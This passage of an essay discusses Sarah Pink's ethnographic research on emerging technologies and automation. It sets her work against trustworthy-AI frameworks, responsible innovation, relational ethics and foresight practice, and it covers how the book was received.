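To use any of this research, planners and engineers have to learn from small groups. In *From ethnography to analysis and insights*, the Halmstad University team explains how it generalises from such groups. Researchers look for themes that recur over time and across participants, including cases where people do different things for the same underlying reason. One driver might leave early and another might keep a bus timetable on the fridge because both dread being late, so a designer should attend to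 that dread. This is a reasonable way to find a principle, and a handful of people can be enough to show that a planner's assumption fails. For example, one grandmother who doesn't respond to prices is enough to refute a scenario in which every household does.

Most planners, though, assume only that enough households will respond, so their claim depends on the proportion that do. The team also says that it always chooses the examples that show a pattern most clearly. This helps an audience understand the pattern, but it also means they are least likely to hear about the people who fit it badly.

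Volvo's designers had a more practical complaint. The company needed hard requirements, but when the researchers first presented their findings at a workshop, they gave detailed accounts of people's lives. One interaction designer later called the event a shock. "What can I learn from research papers?" he asked. "I fall asleep within five minutes." He wanted small, informal "kitchen table meetings". Another developer thought the insights were valuable but said someone would have to translate them into a car manufacturer's working culture. Fors and colleagues report this criticism of their own work, and say they responded by turning their findings into card games, exhibitions and short films that engineers could handle and argue about.

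Pink answers demands for proof or precision by saying that her research "complicates" other methods and does not replace them. Brodersen, Pink and Fors (2024) take this approach in *Automating the first and last mile?*. Transport researchers often treat the short trip between home and a station as a gap, and expect automated shuttles or scooters to fill it and draw people out of their cars. Brodersen, Pink and Fors set out to complicate this view by showing that people's own travel skills and values play a part. A mother who drives to the station because she drops two children off on the way doesn't experience a gap, and a shuttle that carries only her wouldn't help.

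This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an ethnographer should produce forecasts. But it is also rather comfortable, because a researcher who only complicates a plan never has to say whether the planner should drop it. Her colleagues' criticism of the energy scenarios went further and was more useful, because they named particular assumptions that lacked evidence.

No amount of fieldwork would resolve some disagreements. In later projects, the Halmstad team brought Volvo together with the cities of Gothenburg and Helsingborg. The cities wanted to limit private car ownership, while Volvo had been making private cars for about a century.

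## How the book was received and where it stands in debates on responsible technology

### Endorsements and reviews

Two academics endorsed *Emerging Technologies / Life at the Edge of the Future* for its publisher. Dan Podjed, of the Institute for Slovenian Ethnology, complains that stereotypical images of the future, such as flying cars and robots that make breakfast, hide the humans. He praises Pink for concentrating on people and their communities, and for showing what social scientists can contribute to the design of technology for home, mobility and work. Rob Kitchin, of Maynooth University, calls the book "playful and provocative". He likes how it unsettles readers' ideas about the future, and remarks that new technologies "are designed to serve particular interests".

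Endorsements are not independent reviews, because publishers collect them to sell books and print only the favourable ones. No journal in anthropology, design, media or technology studies seems to have published a signed review of the book.

The nearest thing to a review of Pink's book is Pedro dos Santos Maia's 2023 review of *Everyday Automation* in the Italian journal *Tecnoscienza*. Pink co-edited that collection, which includes her chapter *Trust, Ethics and Automation*. Maia thought the contributors steered between the industry, which presents automation as flawless, and critics who find decisions based on data heartless and crude. He wanted more on the environmental harm from making, using and discarding automated devices. *Emerging Technologies* has chapters on air and energy, so this criticism may not apply to it.

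### Trustworthy-AI frameworks

Many official attempts to make technology responsible begin with a list of requirements. In 2019, for example, an expert group advising the European Commission set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. Both developers and outsiders can check a system against such a list.

Pink shares many of these aims. In *Trust, Ethics and Automation*, she calls the wish to build human ethics into machines well intentioned. But she thinks researchers put too much effort into making the machine ethical, and too little into working out how automated systems could become part of "ethical, just and meaningful future environments". Suppose every large employer in a town screens job applicants with the same program. A developer who checked only the program would see that it explains its decisions and treats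 men and women equally, but not that the same man is turned down by all of them.

Pink adds that designing ethics into a product beforehand is a form of risk management, and that the risk is people's distrust. That may be true of a company's motives, but the rules can still protect people. If a welfare agency must have a person review every refusal, a claimant benefits from the review whether or not it makes her trust the agency.

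A regulator could also reply that written standards can be enforced and audited, and that they cover people no ethnographer will ever visit. An inspector can check whether a company tested its system on older users, and a court can decide whether it broke a rule. If people work out what is right only as circumstances unfold, a company can always use its circumstances as an excuse. California could ban Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 because the company needs the state's permission to run them.

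Audits and fieldwork can work together. Pink borrows her definition of automated decision-making (ADM), the use of algorithms and data to make or support decisions, from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. It covers the decision-making model, the algorithm, the data and "the entire political and economic environment surrounding its use". An auditor can inspect the first three fairly easily. In a welfare agency, for example, she could establish that the algorithm is accurate and that staff are free to overrule it. A researcher who spent two weeks in the office might discover that staff never do, because it takes forty minutes of paperwork, and the regulator could then use that finding to write a better rule.

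### Responsible innovation

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten paid more attention to the process of innovation in their 2013 paper "Developing a framework for responsible innovation". They asked innovators to anticipate the possible consequences of their work, reflect on their own assumptions, include the public and change course in response.

Their main example is SPICE, a British project on cooling the planet. Its engineers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground, to test equipment that might one day spray particles into the stratosphere. The water was harmless, but the research council funding the project asked a panel to judge whether the team had considered where the technology might lead and consulted people about it. The council postponed the test in 2011. The team cancelled it the following year, partly because of concerns about a patent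 application.

Pink is closer to responsible innovation than to the lists. She also wants people involved before engineers settle a design, and in *Trust, Ethics and Automation* she cites Stilgoe's later work on the hype around self-driving cars. But responsible innovation starts with an innovation that the innovator invites the public to discuss, while Pink starts with a household or a commute, where the new technology may matter less than a phone or a sick relative.

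The research council could stop SPICE's balloon test because it was paying for it, whereas Pink's research usually has no point at which somebody could say no. A carmaker spending its own money faces no such check unless a regulator creates one.

### Relational ethics

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane objects to how engineers frame problems. Her paper "Algorithmic Injustice" (2021) draws on Afro-feminism and sub-Saharan African philosophy, in which people are understood through their relations with others. Pink quotes her as saying that computing researchers "systematically" discard challenges with no clear solution and work that mainly offers critical analysis, because they consider both outside their fields.

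Pink agrees, and blames the same habit for directing research money towards ethical machines. Birhane also thinks that ideas of fairness and justice keep changing, which fits Pink's everyday ethics. Both can take their suspicion of solutions too far. The seat belt was a technical solution to a well-defined problem, and it has saved many lives.

Birhane and Pink differ over whose experience comes first. Birhane starts with the people whom algorithms harm most. Pink told Snell that her lab studies diverse groups but looks for threads that represent "not a particular voice or a specific group of people". Such threads are useful to a designer whose product has to suit a whole population. But suppose a benefits agency automates its fraud checks. Most claimants get their money sooner, but the system wrongly accuses a few hundred people. A researcher looking for what claimants have in common would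 mainly hear about faster payments. Birhane would begin with the accused, and might naturally ask whether the agency should have built the system at all.

### Halford's question about power

Kitchin's remark about "particular interests" points to a problem that Susan Halford, a sociologist who co-directs the Centre for Sociodigital Futures, raised with Pink in their 2025 podcast. Halford accepted that people make the future partly through what they do every day, but said that some actors have far greater resources and reach, and can change whole institutions. She asked how Pink's research could help to make life feel right when power is so uneven.

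Pink said she doesn't pretend to be able to influence industry or governments directly, and she looks for partners who can carry her findings to the right places. In Sweden and Brazil, she and her colleagues worked with user-experience researchers, who study how people use a company's products, inside big technology organisations. These researchers already know what their company doesn't understand about people and, unlike an outsider, know how to get colleagues to use new findings. Pink added that governments and investors work in shorter cycles than social scientists would like, so researchers have to keep feeding their work into those cycles.

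Halford liked the answer. She thought scholars too often treat governments and companies as monoliths, and said that with the right partners the effects can be profound, if not "Big Bang". She has a point, since a user-experience researcher who suspects that drivers find a warning sound humiliating may not convince the engineers she works with until she can show them a film of a driver switching it off.

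But Halford had asked about resources, and a user-experience team usually has few. It can change the warning sound, but it rarely decides whether the company sells the car or what happens to the data it collects. Pink's reply works best when the company and its customers want the same thing. When they don't, her findings could even strengthen the company, since research on what puts passengers at ease can help it build a safer car or simply a more soothing one. Protecting passengers would then take someone with power over the company, such as a regulator or a court.

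Pink could have drawn a stronger answer from her own work. Energy Consumers Australia, a partner in Digital Energy Futures, represents households and can take findings to the people who make the rules, so it has reason to use evidence that a network company would prefer to ignore.

There is also little evidence so far that such partnerships change major decisions. *Futures Research*, a web page from GESDA, a science-diplomacy organisation in Geneva, presents energy as an early success. It reports that where efforts to win "social acceptance" for energy technologies had failed, companies were open to researchers' ideas of "social readiness" and "social value". These terms may lead to different investments, but the page doesn't name any. It is also not independent evidence, because Pink chairs the GESDA committee on the topic, and Halford and Yolande Strengers are members.

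### Trusted futures

Since 2022 Pink has developed her argument about trust with Emma Quilty, a Monash researcher who writes about technology, power and gender. *Can We Trust Technology?* (Pink and Quilty, 2025) starts from a crisis in which people's trust in organisations and new technologies is falling while governments, companies and research funders spend millions on designing technologies that people will trust. Pink and Quilty question whether tech workers can deliver such technologies. Drawing on ethnographic research with both developers and users of technology, they argue for replacing the goal of trustworthy technology with "trusted futures".

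In *Meet the Author*, Pink explains that a trusted future is one in which people feel, for instance, "confident, safe, included and in control" in their everyday surroundings. A designer trying to make a self-driving taxi trustworthy might ask a nurse what would persuade her to get into one after a late shift. A designer interested in trusted futures would instead ask what would make her journey home feel safe. She might say a lit bus stop and a bus that still runs at midnight, neither of which the taxi company provides.

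Amrute, Caplan and colleagues (2025) make a similar shift in *Trust Issues*, an anthology from the research institute Data & Society. They ask how trust reframes institutions, bodies and knowledge, rather than whether a particular technology is trustworthy. They see trust as "deeply relational", and set it against the breakdown of institutions that protect public health and education.

Pink's idea of trusted futures still depends on feelings, which can be wrong. But two of her four examples, being included and being in control, involve facts an outsider could check, such as whom a service turns away and whether its users can switch it off. That makes the idea easier to test than her earlier account of trust as a feeling about what happens next.

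Knowing what to do is harder when people's feelings conflict. A mother may feel in control because she can follow her son's phone on a map, while he feels out of control for the same reason. Pink told Snell that possible futures will feel different to different people, and that researchers should ask whether those futures conflict. She has not explained how to decide between them, and she says it would be naive to treat trusted futures as a template for design.

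### Foresight and the polycrisis

In "Futures Anthropology for the Polycrisis", a 2025 article in *Anthropological Forum*, Pink discusses the organisations that advise governments about the future. "Polycrisis" is a fashionable word for several converging crises, such as climate change, war and unregulated technology. International organisations increasingly respond to these crises with foresight, which uses organised methods to explore possible futures and guide decisions.

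In the podcast, Pink builds on the work of the anthropologist Janet Roitman to argue that crisis is part of the ongoing state of affairs in which people live, not a peak that waits for someone to solve it. She objects that calling the world's troubles a polycrisis makes them look like one big problem, with foresight as the solution. But the most common foresight method is a short workshop, often for leaders who already have power. Foresight teams also rely on surveys that other people designed for other purposes. So they produce knowledge that fits the organisers' definition of the problem, and may never find out that the definition was poor.

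This repeats Pink's argument against techno-solutionism, but applies it to foresight instead of self-driving cars. She had made a related criticism of IBM's article on trust in AI, which left out the people who would have to live with the technology.

Not all anthropologists share her doubts about the word. *Polycrisis* (2023), an article in *Anthropology Today*, cautiously welcomes it as a way to account for the consequences of crises that affect one another. A drought that raises food prices and then brings down a government is hard to describe as three separate events.

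Pink also judges foresight by its results. She says that experts were already recommending it in the 1990s as a way to deal with the sustainability crisis, and that the crisis has got worse. The formula "simply doesn't work", according to the announcement of her April 2026 seminar, Malmö University's *FUTURES Thoughts*. The seminar's title is an invitation to "burst the foresight bubble together".

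This is her weakest argument. Foresight may have produced good warnings that governments ignored for lack of political will, and they might have ignored better knowledge of everyday life too. Nobody can say how much worse things would have been without foresight. Her point about who attends the workshops is much stronger, because organisers could act on it at their next meeting.

### The case for foresight

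Organisations have to make decisions whose effects will last for decades, and foresight gives them an orderly way to discuss what might go wrong. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) describes it as a way to identify what is driving change, and where the uncertainties lie, to inform decisions today. The council and the United Nations Environment Programme have run a joint foresight exercise on planetary health and human wellbeing.

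Snell told Pink that her team at an institute in Copenhagen looks for "critical uncertainties", the ones whose outcome is likely to matter most to a particular organisation or group. Clients often treat uncertainty as a flaw, and she tries to present it as something they need in order to prepare. They also have to explore futures they would rather avoid. For example, the director of an electricity network who expects most households to buy electric cars might have to plan for a suburb where hardly anyone does. The exercise can be useful even if that suburb never exists, because she may notice that her whole budget depends on people buying the cars.

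An afternoon is also much shorter than a year and a half with five families, and Snell didn't claim it was enough. She said futurists sometimes struggle to capture the social side of the future, and easily end up extrapolating from today when they look 10 to 15 years ahead. She hoped Pink could help her with these blind spots.

Some anthropologists want to use foresight methods themselves. Van Voorst (2025), in *Futures thinking as collaborative practice in anthropology*, recommends combining scenarios with a qualitative version of the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions in rounds and can revise their views after seeing others' answers. She acknowledges that anthropologists have long been sceptical of such tools because corporations co-opted them, but thinks their basic purpose suits a discipline that is trying to decolonise itself. The International Science Council's guide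 also has a chapter on community-led and Indigenous foresight. Pink calls such work well meaning, but in the Malmö announcement she says that neither participatory foresight, "however ethically grounded", nor academic theorising about the future is enough, and calls for collaboration across sectors.

Pink is much less hostile to foresight than the talk of bursting bubbles suggests. She told Snell that she wants to develop "new models of foresight" that take everyday life into account. A companion lecture in Malmö, Media Evolution's *Futures thoughts with Sarah Pink* (2026), was part of a series on foresight, and its hosts were collaborating on "more and better foresight work".

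The GESDA page is also conciliatory, calling the new qualitative methods complementary to existing forecasting and foresight. It recommends putting questions from ethnographic research into large surveys to see whether the findings hold at scale. Drawing on the opinions of experts in the field, GESDA forecasts that most of the significant breakthroughs in futures research will come within five to ten years.
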